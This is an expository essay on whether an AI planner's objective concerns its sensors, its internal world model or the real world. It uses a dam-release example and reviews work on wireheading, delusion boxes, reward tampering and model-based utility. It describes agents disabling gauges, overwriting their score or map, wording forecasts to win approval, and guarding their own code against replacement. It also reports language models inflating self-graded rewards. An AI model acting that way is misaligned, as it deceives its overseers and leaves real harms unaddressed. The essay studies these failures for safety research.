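# Planner objectives over an internal world model and over the actual world

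## How a planner scores plans, and three things the score can be about

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing what to do by working out beforehand what would follow from each option. A chess program plans, and so does a robot that tries out routes in its memory before it moves. Such a program usually cannot experiment on the real situation, so it tests its options on a representation of it and scores the predicted outcomes. When it picks the option with the best score, it may be ranking states of the real world, or only states of its own representation.

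To illustrate the difference, suppose a dam stands above a town. Before each storm, software called the planning service proposes schedules for releasing water and scores each one by the number of homes it predicts will flood. Engineers read the proposals and decide whether to carry one out. The service cannot open the gates itself.

### The parts of a planner

A planner searches over candidate plans and returns the one with the best score. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties in describing agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) treat most optimisation as some variant of choosing the option to which a function gives the highest score. The dam service, for example, might generate ten thousand schedules and return the one with the best score.

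The simplest plan is an hourly list of gate settings. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines plans more broadly, as mappings from situations to actions, because a fixed list of actions rarely runs as expected. Such a plan might release 300 cubic metres a second, but drop to 150 if the river at the bridge passes four metres. The framework also treats actions that change the world and actions that gather information the same way, so a plan may include sending out a surveyor or taking a gauge offline.

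To score a schedule, the service needs a world model, an internal representation of how the environment responds to actions. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, expresses it as a probability distribution over the next state, observation and reward, given the present state and an action. Because the prediction depends on the action, the dam's model can give the river level under different schedules, whereas a weather forecast gives only the rain. Feeding each predicted state back into the model produces a rollout, here an imagined storm from its first hour to its last.

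The service doesn't measure everything the model tracks. Rain and river gauges send readings, but no instrument measures how wet the soil is across the hills or counts flooded homes. The model has a variable for each, called a latent variable, and infers its value from the readings.

The inference can follow Bayes' rule. Say the model gives a 20% chance that water has entered a district of 200 homes, so the expected number of flooded homes is 40. The nearby gauge reads high nine times in ten when the district has flooded and one time in ten when it is dry. A high reading then raises the probability to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), about 69%, and the expected number of flooded homes to about 138. Kaelbling and colleagues call the resulting distribution over possible states of the world a belief state. If computed correctly, the belief state contains everything in the past record that bears on the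 present state. Kaelbling and colleagues reject the shortcut of keeping only the most probable state, which in the dam example would mean treating the district as dry despite a 20% chance that it has flooded.

The last part is the objective, the rule that assigns a score to an outcome. If the planner maximises the expected score, the objective is usually called a utility function. For the dam, the score can be minus the number of flooded homes.

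### The model score and the true score

Let $M(p)$ be the distribution over outcomes that the model predicts if the engineers carry out plan $p$, and let $U$ be the utility function. The model score of the plan is the expected utility of the predicted outcomes $s$:

$$V_M(p) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim M(p)}[U(s)]$$

Let $W(p)$ be the distribution over what would really follow in the valley. The true score is the expected utility of the real outcomes $w$:

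$$V_W(p) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim W(p)}[U^*(w)]$$

The star distinguishes two functions that take different inputs. $U$ reads a variable labeled "homes flooded" from the computer's memory, while $U^*$ counts the actual flooded houses. Writing one function for both would assume that the variable stands for those houses, and the difficulty of ensuring that it does is called the pointers problem.

Suppose the service compares two schedules. According to the model, holding the water back has a 90% chance of flooding 10 homes and a 10% chance that the reservoir overtops and floods 300. Its model score is −(9 + 30) = −39. Releasing early floods 30 low-lying homes for certain, which scores −30, so the planner returns the early release. But if the real chance of overtopping is 2%, the true score of holding back is −(9.8 + 6) = −15.8, and the planner has returned the worse schedule. The calculation could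 not have exposed the error, because the program contains $M$ and $U$ but not $W$.

### Three objectives for the same service

The engineers want dry homes. A service that appears to serve that end could have any of three objectives.

The service could have an observation-based objective, which scores what its sensors and other inputs deliver. Suppose that when the gauge at the town bridge passes a certain mark, an alarm system texts every household in the valley, and each household with water indoors replies. The service would then look for the schedule with the fewest of these replies, which are its flood reports. It could instead have a model-internal objective and look for the schedule with the fewest flooded homes in the states its model predicts. Or it could have a world-state preference for fewer homes actually flooding, regardless of what reports anyone receives or how anyone represents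 the flooding.

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an essay that classifies agents by what their utility function ranges over, has much the same division into observations, internal states and states of the environment. It adds a class of agents that value actions for their own sake, as a dam service might if it scored a schedule by its likeness to last year's. The essay also points out that when every state of the environment produces a different observation, the same agent fits either an observation-based or an environment-based description. The valley is in roughly this situation on an ordinary day, when the gauge works, the households answer and the model's map is up to date. All three objectives would then rank the schedules in about the same order, so the engineers could not tell from the proposals which one the service had.

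The objectives separate on unusual schedules. Here are three for the next storm, with invented numbers:

| Schedule | Flood reports that arrive | Flooded homes in the model | Homes that really flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release early | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Release late, with the bridge gauge off for maintenance | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Divert water into an old side channel | 60 | 5 | 60 |

With the gauge off, no texts go out and no replies come back, though 50 homes flood. The model includes the gauge and the alarm, so it predicts both the floods and the lack of replies. The model is wrong about the side channel, because its map shows five farmhouses there and a builder has put up 55 new homes since the survey. A planner that minimises reports would therefore switch off the gauge, one that minimises flooded homes in the model would use the side channel, and one that minimises real flooded homes would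 choose the early release.

An observation-based planner also has to forecast. Before the storm, it would predict 5 reports from the side channel because its model lacks the new houses, and the other 55 would come in too late to affect the choice. Its objective is observation-based because of the variable it scores, and the gauge shutdown still has the best score on that variable, with zero.

A planner that correctly forecasts its own future readings cannot expect to lower the number of flooded homes its model predicts by shutting off the gauge, so a model-internal objective does not favour the shutdown. In the district of 200 homes, leaving the gauge on gives a 26% chance of a high reading, after which the model would predict about 138 flooded homes, and a 74% chance of a low one, after which it would predict about 5. The average is 40, the same as the prediction with no reading.

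Writers on AI safety have described many cases like the gauge. In Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an agent's task is to put an apricot on a plate, and a human observer presses a reward button when they see one there. The agent could make a fake apricot, seize the button, change how the button affects the reward signal, or control the signal directly. Each of these breaks the connection between apricot and reward at a different point. The same can happen at the dam, where someone could wall off the water around the gauge, cut its cable, disable the texts or overwrite the counter that adds up the replies. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent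 Agents* describes the extreme case, a "delusion box", which is an imaginary device that gives an agent control over all its inputs.

### Why the real state of the valley is out of reach

Writing only the world-state preference into the code is difficult because a program computes on values in its memory, and those values come from a sensor, from somebody typing them in, or from calculation on other values. A surveyor who goes door to door after the storm gives the service better information than a text message does, but the service still receives an entry in a file, and the surveyor may have missed a house.

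In Everitt and colleagues' formal model, neither the agent nor the function that computes its reward has full access to the state of the environment; both work from observations. An agent can compress its history of actions and observations into a belief state, but the belief state cannot contain more information than the history did. If nothing in the dam's records distinguishes a flooded housing estate from a field, the planner cannot infer that the estate is there. *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving*, a technical work on planning under uncertainty, likewise expresses plans over states of information, not states of the world, because the world's states cannot be observed directly. The same limit applies to the paperclip maximiser, a stock example of an agent with goals about the world. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* defines its utility as the number of paperclips in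 the environment, but acknowledges that in practice the agent would have to approximate such functions with abstractions.

So a designer who wants fewer homes to flood can score two things, the incoming reports and the variables of the model. Scoring these can still serve the real goal. Everitt and colleagues show that if some fixed policy reliably performs a task, there is also a rule that rewards only that policy and uses only the record of actions and observations. In their example, an agent in a small grid should push diamonds to a goal area, and the rule gives a reward if the agent steps up, steps right and then stops. They admit that the rule is of little practical use, since anyone able to write it could more easily program the behaviour itself. For the dam, engineers could write such a rule only if they already knew the right schedule.

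Better sensors help up to a point. Taylor et al. (2016), who survey open problems in aligning machine learning systems, imagine training a system to put food in a room with a camera, a scale and a human judge to check the result. The training data would look the same for a real sandwich and for an object that fools all three. Taylor et al. expect that adding harder-to-deceive sensors would scale badly to highly capable systems, and would prefer the system to learn a goal that gives a low score to fooling every sensor at once. A model-internal objective is a natural candidate for such a goal, because a model can represent a street as wet while the gauge there is silent, which a count of reports cannot do.

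### The question about the model-internal objective

If the designers take this route and the only objective in the code is the number of flooded homes in the model, does the service in effect have a world-state preference?

Ordinary human motives suggest that a preference can be about the world even when it is evaluated through a model. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, writes that his dogs are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges them reasonably happy. He bases this judgement on a mental model, but he cares about the dogs themselves, and he would avoid delusions that kept him from knowing how they are. If relying on a model prevented a preference from being about the world, nobody could have a preference about anything out of sight.

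Kaelbling and colleagues raise the opposite worry. Their planner's reward for a belief state is the average reward over the states it might be in, so it seems to be "rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". They reply that the belief state comes from a correct model, so its probabilities are the true ones and so is the expected reward. In the dam example, if $M$ matches $W$ and the model's variable stands for the houses, then $V_M(p) = V_W(p)$ for every plan.

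The reply depends on the model being correct. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent inside its environment is smaller than the environment and so cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. Zidan and colleagues likewise say that a world model is not a perfect simulator. Even if the dam's model includes the housing estate, it will always omit something else, such as a blocked culvert. Perhaps making the model more and more accurate would, for practical purposes, turn the objective into one about reality, but that needs a separate argument.

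The side channel does not settle the question either, although the model and the valley differ most on that schedule. An engineer who cared only about dry homes and had the same out-of-date map would also divert the water. The choice therefore fits a preference about the valley combined with a false belief as well as it fits a preference about the model. Telling the two apart requires an act that changes the model but not the valley, such as deleting a street from the map. If a system scored the deletion as an improvement, it would be hard to say that it preferred dry homes.

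The scoring rule matters even for a service that never operates a gate, because engineers who adopt the top schedule put into effect whatever rule ranked it first. They would probably strike out a gauge shutdown in the middle of a storm. The side channel is harder to catch, because the forecast they read comes from the same model that ranked the schedules, and it lists five wet farmhouses. Experience corrects such mistakes slowly, since the engineers can check the forecast only for the schedule they carry out.

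The answer also affects how the service would treat the engineers. $V_M(p)$ is the expected utility if they carry out $p$, so it doesn't depend on whether they accept the schedule. A service that ranks schedules this way can't raise its score by persuading anyone. A designer could instead have it rate its own messages by the predicted state of the valley after the engineers have read them. Their reactions would then affect the score, and a forecast worded to win approval could outscore a candid one. If the service had a preference about real homes and could predict its readers, it would seem to favour this second arrangement, because a good schedule protects no homes if the engineers reject it.

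## Computing utility from a learned model

Ring and Orseau introduced the delusion box in 2011 to work out which agents would corrupt their own inputs if they could. Each of the agent's actions has two parts. One part acts on the surroundings, and the other is a small program that the box applies to each observation before it reaches the agent. The program initially leaves observations unchanged, but the agent may replace it at any step. At the dam, the box would be a filter between the households' flood reports and the counter that adds them up, and the planning service would control the filter's settings.

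### Why an agent scored on observations opens the box

The agents in the argument are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a rational agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No real computer could run it, but it is useful here because it always finds the best strategy for its objective, so a bad result can't be due to poor search.

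Take an agent that receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation and tries to collect as much of it as possible. With the box, it can set the reward to 1 at every step. Write $P(DB)$ for the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and $\bar r$ for the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box earns 1 per step if the box exists and, at worst, nothing if it doesn't. Leaving it alone earns $\bar r$ if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't. So the average values per step satisfy

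$$V(\text{use}) > P(DB) \cdot 1$$

$$V(\text{not use}) < P(DB)\cdot \bar r + (1 - P(DB))\cdot 1$$

Using the box is certain to be worth more than leaving it alone once $P(DB) > 1/(2-\bar r)$, where $P(DB)$ is the agent's probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ is its average reward for acting honestly. Suppose the dam service gets a reward of 1 when no household reports a flood, and honest scheduling earns it 0.8 on average. The threshold is then 1/1.2, or about 83%. If the service were 90% sure the box existed, using it would be worth at least 0.90 and leaving it alone at most 0.82. The service could prefer the box at a lower probability, because the comparison assumes that honest scheduling always earns the full reward if the box doesn't exist.

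A goal-seeking agent fares worse if it can recognise its goal only by its observations. Ring and Orseau halve the utility of such a goal for each step taken to reach it. Suppose each step is an hour and the goal is an all-clear message, which honest work would bring after 24 hours and the box could forge in one. The agent then does better with the box if $P(DB)$ exceeds $2^{-23}$, about one in eight million.

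They call these results "statements" supported by "arguments" because they don't have full proofs. They also assume the agent has already explored enough to be as sure of the box as the argument requires.

An agent that opens the box need not become idle. The agent that collects rewards only has to overwrite its reward, so it still receives the rest of its information. Ring and Orseau also consider a version whose code the environment can rewrite. They argue that, in a simplified case, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only task is to keep its code intact. A dam service in that position could use accurate information about anyone planning to replace it, but would have little use for information about the town.

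One of their agents, which seeks knowledge, does avoid constant use of the box. It tries to make observations that rule out as many candidate environments as possible. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau explained that the agent avoids the box because it can't learn anything new from a signal it wrote itself. But the 2011 version worked only in deterministic environments. In a noisy one, it might mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever. Orseau conceded that this could well be called self-delusion, and he was then finishing a version without the defect. Even a sound version would be no use to the engineers, because it would seek information and they want fewer flooded homes.

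Experiments with learning systems have produced the same behaviour. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), language models answered a question and then graded their own answer. In one condition the grade was the reward, while in the other the reward depended on whether the answer was right. Both conditions used the same prompt, so any extra grade inflation in the first must have come from control over the reward. In that condition the reward rose close to its maximum of 1.0 while accuracy stayed low, and the effect was worst in ambiguous tasks.

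*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports a failure beyond what the 2011 argument would predict. Its agents learned by a standard reinforcement-learning method and could top up their own signal of satisfied need. In both tasks, they finished with their needs relieved but the task unsolved. Solving the task was optimal at every setting the experimenters checked, so the agents must have developed the habit of topping up through imperfect learning. A modest penalty for topping up was enough to restore their performance on the task.

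### From a history to a model to a score

Hibbard proposes changing the input to the utility function. His agent infers a model of its environment from its history $h = (a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_t, o_t)$, the record of every action it took and every observation that followed. It then computes utility from the states of that model.

The agent first selects a model:

$$\lambda(h) := \operatorname{argmax}_{q \in Q} P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

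$Q$ is the set of candidate models, and each candidate $q$ is a program that may contain random steps. $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that $q$, given the agent's actions, would produce the observations in $h$. $\rho(q)$ is the probability the agent gives to $q$ before it has any evidence. Hibbard sets it to $2^{-|q|}$, where $|q|$ is the length of the program in bits, so each extra bit halves this probability. $\lambda(h)$ is the candidate with the largest product $P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$. By Bayes' rule, this product is proportional to the probability of $q$ given $h$, so $\lambda(h)$ is the most probable model given the history.

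With few observations, a model's higher prior can outweigh another model's better fit to the data. Hibbard's toy program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so it gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. Suppose a program one bit shorter models a fair coin. It gives the same observations a probability of 0.125, almost as much, and its prior is twice as large, so the agent adopts it. After thirty observations with 24 ones, Hibbard's program makes the record more than 300 times as probable as the coin program does, which outweighs the coin program's larger prior.

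Next the agent has to find the part of the chosen model that represents what its designers care about. The designers can't name a variable in advance, because the agent learns the model after they have written the utility function. Instead they write a specification, such as "homes in the valley with water indoors", and a matching procedure links it to a structure in the model. Hibbard allows specifications made of text, images, sounds or tables, so a person might be specified by name, address and photographs.

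With $q_0 = \lambda(h)$ as the chosen model, the utility of a history is

$$u(h) := \sum_{z \in Z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

$Z$ is the set of possible histories of the model's internal states, which underlie the observations. $P(z \mid h, q_0)$ is the probability of the state history $z$, given the model and the agent's history $h$ of actions and observations. $u_{q_0}(h, z)$ is the utility of $h$ if $z$ is what happened. The sum is the average of these utilities, weighted by the probability of each $z$.

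Hibbard's utilities run from 0 to 1, so the district of 200 homes can score 1 if it stays dry and 0 if it floods. With the 20% chance of flooding, the utility is 0.8. A high reading on the nearby gauge lowers it to about 0.31, and a low reading raises it to about 0.97.

Suppose the service put a bucket of dry air around the gauge, forcing a low reading. The bucket would then be part of the history. A model that has learned what the bucket does gives a low reading the same probability whether the district is flooded or dry, so Bayes' rule leaves the chance of a flood at 20% and the utility at 0.8. A service scored on the reading would get the maximum score. This is why Hibbard insists that utility must depend on actions as well as observations; otherwise the agent couldn't account for having blinded itself. He sees no conflict with Ring and Orseau's results, because their vulnerable agents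 computed utility from observations alone.

### Why the agent keeps looking

So far, the agent gains nothing from the box but also has no reason to stay out of it. Hibbard uses two small example worlds to give it a reason.

His second, simpler world contains a hidden bit. The bit keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random one. At each step the agent guesses the next value, earning 1 if right and 0 if wrong. It normally sees the bit, but it also has a switch that replaces what it sees with a value it chooses.

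The agent learns its model during a training period before the scoring starts. If it turns the switch on for a step or two and off again, the old value reappears. Something other than the observation must therefore have stored the value, so the model needs one variable for the bit and another for what the agent sees. The specification, "the environment variable that is observed", binds to the variable for the bit.

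With the switch off, the agent can predict the bit on three steps out of four and has even odds on the fourth. Its long-run utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it leaves the switch on, it learns nothing about the bit and gets 0.5. An agent scored on what it sees would come out the other way, because it could feed itself its own guess every time:

| What the guess has to match | Switch off | Switch left on |
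|---|---|---|
| The bit, as a variable in the model | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| The value the agent sees | 0.875 | 1 |

The upper row is Hibbard's, and the lower row follows from the rules of his example. He doesn't mention that an agent that looks once after each redraw knows the bit until the next one, so it could leave the switch on for the other three steps and still average 0.875. The example rules out permanent delusion, but the agent is indifferent to being deluded during those three steps.

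His first world is stricter, with three hidden bits, $s$, $r$ and $v$. At each step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. The new $s$ is true if exactly one of the old $r$ and $v$ was true, but this result is reversed with probability 1%. The agent sees $s$ and $v$ unless it turns on a switch like the one above. It earns 1 whenever its guess matches $r$, "the environment variable that is not observed".

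An agent can infer a variable it never sees from the behavior of the variables it does see. The two visible bits run through a cycle of seven configurations, but a pair of bits has only four possible states, so the visible bits can't be the whole mechanism. The cycle also usually resumes in the right place after the agent has had the switch on for a while, so the count must continue out of sight. Hibbard wrote a short program that tried 1,458 candidate sets of rules of the simplest possible kind, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle.

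Hibbard proves in Proposition 3 that an agent with this model won't use the switch. Let $r'$ be the model's version of $r$, and let $p$ be the probability that $r'$ is true. The agent's expected utility is $p$ if it guesses "true" and $1-p$ if it guesses "false". Both are 0.5 when $p = 0.5$, and the expected utility of the better guess rises as $p$ moves towards 0 or 1. The agent therefore does best in futures where it can see $s$ and $v$, because it can estimate $r'$ more sharply there. With the switch on, it would have to infer the bits from old observations, and at each step there is a 1% chance that the sequence has departed from its pattern. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard 2015) puts the agent's accuracy at 0.99 with the switch off and 0.5 with it on. The 0.99 looks too low, since $r$ copies a value of $s$ that the agent has just seen, but a higher figure would only strengthen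 the argument.

In both worlds the agent earns utility by guessing bits correctly, and its actions never affect those bits. The dam service is different because its schedules change which homes flood, but it has the same reason to keep looking as long as it can still act on what it learns.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that water will reach the 200-home district by morning, and that the gauge gives early warning with the same reliability as before. The service can also recommend a diversion that protects the district but floods 50 homes elsewhere. Without the gauge, waiting is better, with an expected loss of 40 homes. With the gauge, the service can divert after a high reading, which comes 26% of the time, and wait after a low one. The expected loss is then 0.26 × 50 + 0.74 × 5.4, or 17 homes. The gauge is therefore worth 23 homes to a service that scores only the states of its model, but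 it is worth nothing after the service makes its last decision of the night.

### How far the examples reach

Hibbard states that $r'$ in the utility function "refers to the variable in the agent's model", not the one in the environment. Proposition 3 therefore concerns an agent trying to match its guess to $r'$. The guess also matches the real $r$ because the training period has, with overwhelming probability, given the agent the right model. An agent with the wrong model might observe its environment just as faithfully and still be wrong about $r$ every time.

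Hibbard (2013) acknowledges in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the method needs an accurate model, and adds that an inaccurate one causes failures much simpler than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes the pistol on the table for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. That is a fair reply, since no objective would prevent that mistake, but the score's connection to the world still depends mostly on the model's accuracy. Hibbard's 2015 book accepts this because the agent can't access the environment itself.

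The motive to keep looking also depends on having something left to find out. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything without further observations. It therefore neither loses nor gains by opening the box, and a small saving in effort would be enough to make it do so. Hibbard answers in the book that our universe is fundamentally stochastic and no agent will ever predict it perfectly.

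I̶n̶ ̶f̶a̶c̶t̶The answer is about the universe, though, and the value of an observation to a planner depends on how uncertain its model is.

A service that had learned from thirty calm years might assign zero probability to a jammed spillway. It would then assign no value to a camera on the spillway, no matter how random the world really is.

The selection step also discards uncertainty between models, because it keeps one and drops the others. Suppose one program, with a probability of 55%, models a culvert under the town as clear, and another, with a probability of 45%, models it as blocked. The agent adopts the first and predicts every future from it. It therefore assigns no value to inspecting the culvert, although an inspection would settle a nearly even question. Hibbard's partial remedy is to let the agent keep learning after the training period by mixing its real utility function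 with the one it trained on. The binding between specification and model may then change too. He also notes that no known algorithm finds the most probable program, so a real agent would use an approximation.

Hibbard lists as a limitation that he demonstrates the approach "by examples rather than a proof" covering some broad class of agents. In both examples, the agent can tamper with observations but not with the model itself, so they don't show whether it would alter the model to get a high score.

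Hibbard's largest assumption is that the utility function comes with a working algorithm for matching specifications to structures in the model. He doesn't discuss how that algorithm would work. In his toy worlds a phrase picks out exactly one bit. A learned model of the valley might contain water depths for ten thousand map squares, a count of text messages and a forecast of insurance claims, but nothing that corresponds to a home. If nothing matches, he says, the agent fails or keeps searching. He expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that do match. *Universal agents and utility functions*, by contrast, calls recognising and describing the patterns we value a strictly harder problem than specifying rewards.

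Everitt and colleagues recast the proposal as a reward computed from the agent's belief state. They show that if the function computing the reward misreads some belief states, the agent may be able to earn reward by getting into those states. They add a condition on the evidence: training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent progress on the task only if some possible observation would reveal that progress. The condition holds in their grid world with diamonds, because the agent's observations start out accurate and the agent can restore them after a corruption. At the dam, a model that never receives observations from inside the houses doesn't need a variable for wet floors.

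### Films, drills and delusions the model leaves out

Hibbard gives watching a film as an everyday example of delusion, since it fills his senses with things that aren't happening. Because he knows films are make-believe, what he sees updates his models of make-believe worlds, not his model of the real one, and the two kinds of model play very different roles in his motives. The dam service would need the same separation during a drill, when engineers send it invented gauge readings. If it kept drills separate from real storms, it would have no reason to request a drill with pleasant readings.

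The separation is easy when something marks the false observations as false. The engineers can announce a drill, and in the two toy worlds the agent flips the switch itself, so the action is in its history. The separation is harder when a sensor is blocked, because nothing marks its observations as false.

Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, divides the delusion box into an easy problem and a hard one. In the easy problem, the agent's model represents the box as a delusion box. Computing utility from the model solves this problem, because the agent sees no benefit in the box when it plans, and gets no credit if it ends up inside by accident and knows that it has. The hard problem is that nobody can build a perfect model of the real world, so there may be situations that work like a delusion box but that the model represents as ordinary life. Hibbard's examples do not address the hard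 problem, since their agents learn exactly how the switch works before the scoring begins.

At the dam, a hard case could arise without tampering. Suppose slow releases let silt settle around the bridge gauge, making it read low. The model learns that low readings follow slow releases. Because it has no variable for silt, it infers that the river is lower and fewer homes are flooded, so it gives slow releases a better score. The service then proposes more slow releases, and each one leaves more silt.

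## Whether changing the model counts as success

Hibbard's agents could block their own observations but could not alter the model from which they computed their score. A planning service on an ordinary computer lacks that protection, because its map of the valley is a file, its count of flooded homes is a number in memory, and a plan could include instructions to change either one.

This suggests an objection to every model-internal objective. If success means that a variable in the model has a low value, the planner can succeed by writing a low value into that variable, which takes much less work than keeping water out of houses. Its objective would not depend on whether the valley flooded, so it would produce good schedules only as long as it had no access to its own files.

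Two contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, debated this in 2012. Their example, a machine in a very simple world, leaves less room for vagueness than a dam does.

### A paperclip maximiser in the Game of Life

Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each live or dead. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state based on how many of its neighbours are live. Some patterns stay the same, such as a two-by-two square called a block. Others, called gliders, travel across the grid, and a large enough pattern can work as a computer.

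An earlier post by cousin_it, *Imagine a world where minds run on physics*, described such a computer. The computer contains a description of the whole grid, including itself, which is possible because a program can be written to contain its own source code. Its output is a number in a register that controls a pair of guns, which build things by colliding gliders. The program searches for a proof that a certain number in the register would leave the grid with the most possible blocks, which stand in for paperclips. When it finds a proof, it writes that number to the register and halts.

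The 2012 argument took place in the comments on *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, a request for arguments that a machine's intelligence doesn't limit what its goals can be. A commenter, Dmytry, wrote that people who build practical AI define its goals on internal representations, which makes wireheading "a perfectly valid perfect solution to the goals". In his view, only added constraints prevent it. cousin_it offered his machine as a counterexample, and Dmytry asked why it wouldn't fire a glider at itself. The glider could change the cells that store the goal's definition so that the goal counted as achieved without any new blocks.

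cousin_it answered that the program is like one that goes through the whole numbers looking for a solution to an equation. Say the equation is $N + 3 = 10$, and returning 12 would somehow cause the stored equation to change to $N + 3 = 15$. The program still rejects 12, because 12 doesn't solve the equation it is checking. Another commenter, Vladimir_Nesov, added that the machine's map depicts both the blocks and the map itself, as separate things, so a goal can concern the blocks and ignore their picture.

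The dam service can test each of its proposals in the same way against the condition "no home in the valley floods". One proposal is to overwrite the condition with "true". The model predicts that the stored condition will then read "true" and that 30 homes will be under water, so the proposal fails the test.

Dmytry then asked whether the machine could distinguish two events in the world that lead to the same state of its map. He compared this to uploading a dying relative's mind into a robot body, which some people would call a rescue while others would say the relative was gone, depending on what their maps treat as the same person. He wrote that a "zillion world states" correspond to the same point on the machine's map as the grid full of paperclips. He also doubted that the map could be accurate, since the machine occupies only a small part of the grid it has to describe. He agreed that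 one could build a program that solves a problem in a simulation and has its answer carried out for real, but he denied that this would be an AI wanting to do something to the real world.

I think cousin_it is right about the glider, and this defeats the objection as it was first put.

The program tests each candidate against the condition as it stands during the search, so a candidate gets no advantage from changing the condition later. Dmytry's second point is true, but it does not restore the objection. Every preference treats some different states of the world as equal. For example, an engineer who counts flooded homes ignores the colour of their doors. Treating states as equal does harm when it hides a difference that matters, such as the housing estate by the side channel, but it gives the service no reason to delete a street.

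However, cousin_it's machine owes much of its safety to making one decision and then halting, so nothing that happens to its memory afterwards can affect its choices. Eugine_Nier, another commenter, accepted the mathematics but pointed out that the machine starts with a completely accurate model and takes no input from its surroundings. The proposed remedy was to let the machine build a second one that could sense and modify itself. cousin_it admitted that this leaves the whole problem to the first machine and is "not really satisfying". Under the earlier post, Nesov had raised the related worry that errors accumulate if each machine builds a slightly worse successor. The dam service is in a harder position than cousin_it's machine because, before the next storm, it will read its objective again from memory that today's plan can change.

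### Applying the objective or predicting its output

A planner that handles one storm after another can choose its plans in two ways. It can apply its current scoring rule to the outcomes it predicts, or it can predict the score its scoring module will later produce and choose the plan with the best predicted score. The two methods agree as long as nothing interferes with the module, so a programmer might not notice which one she had written.

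They come apart if the service's proposals can include work on its own computer. Say the early release floods 30 homes, 20 of them on Mill Lane:

| Proposal | Flooded homes the model predicts | Count the module will show afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Release early | 30 | 30 |
| Release early and delete Mill Lane from the map | 30 | 10 |
| Release late and fix the count at zero | 50 | 0 |

A service that chooses by the later count picks the last proposal, which floods the most homes. A service that applies its present rule to the predicted outcomes rejects that proposal and ranks the other two equally. The second service gains nothing by deleting Mill Lane, although this table gives no reason against the deletion either.

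The service has a reason to keep its map intact if today's planning includes the next storm. Suppose it will then have to choose between flooding 12 homes elsewhere and flooding the 20 on Mill Lane. With the full map it would flood the 12, but with the Mill Lane homes deleted it would send the water there. Today's model therefore predicts that the deletion would lead to 8 more flooded homes.

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) drew this distinction for idealised agents. A reward maximiser seeks futures in which it receives high rewards, so it has a reason to take control of their source. Dewey's alternative, the observation-utility maximiser, has a utility function $U$ over the whole history of its actions and observations. It chooses the action with the highest expected value of $U$, computed with the function it has when it chooses.

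In a newsgroup thread that Tyler (2011) opened about the paper, Curt Welch objected that such agents are reward maximisers after all. He argued that any real agent needs hardware to calculate the expected value, so it amounts to two machines, one that calculates a number and one that picks actions to make that number large. The second then has the usual incentive to corrupt the first. Dewey replied by asking how altering its utility function would help an agent bring about futures that score highly under its current one.

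Welch is right about the two parts, but the part that chooses compares values that the other part has already calculated for plans not yet carried out. Breaking the calculating part tomorrow would not change today's values. Dewey's answer does not address errors already in the calculating part.

The distinction resembles the one philosophers make between using a word and mentioning it. "Paris is large" uses the name to talk about a city, whereas "'Paris' has five letters" mentions the name to talk about the name itself. Similarly, a service uses its scoring rule when it looks for schedules with few flooded homes. If it instead looks for schedules after which the rule will return a low count, it only mentions the rule, and any event that lowers the count satisfies the search, whether or not it prevents flooding.

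Demski's post *Stable Pointers to Value II* compares this remedy with punishing tampering. To punish tampering, a designer has to list every form of it in advance, but the system keeps learning and may find forms that aren't on the list. The engineers could penalise overwriting the count, deleting streets and renaming them, and still miss something. Applying the present rule removes the motive for all of these.

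Applying the present rule to predictions does not remove every motive for self-deception. Demski notes that an observation-utility agent trained to build bridges could still play a video of bridge-building to its own camera, because its utility function takes observations as input. At the dam, a service that applies its present rule to predicted flood reports would not change the rule but would still switch off the bridge gauge. The designers therefore have to decide separately what the rule takes as input and whether the planner applies the rule or predicts its output. Hibbard's proposal concerns the first decision, and Dewey's concerns the second.

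### Tampering with the scoring rule and with beliefs

Everitt and colleagues work out which of these designs give an agent a reason to tamper. They say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. They draw the agent's situation as a causal diagram. If no path of arrows runs from the agent's action through its scoring rule to its reward, the agent has no instrumental goal to influence the rule. The presence of such a path shows only that the agent could have that goal.

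In their notation, $S_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $\Theta_t$ is the scoring rule in force at that time, and $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ is the reward the rule gives to the state. An agent planning at time $k$ until the end of its task at time $m$ can maximise the expected value of either sum:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

An agent can score each future state with the reward function (RF) in force at that time, in which case it may gain by changing that function. It can instead score every future state with the reward function in force now. Everitt and colleagues call this second method current-RF optimisation and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

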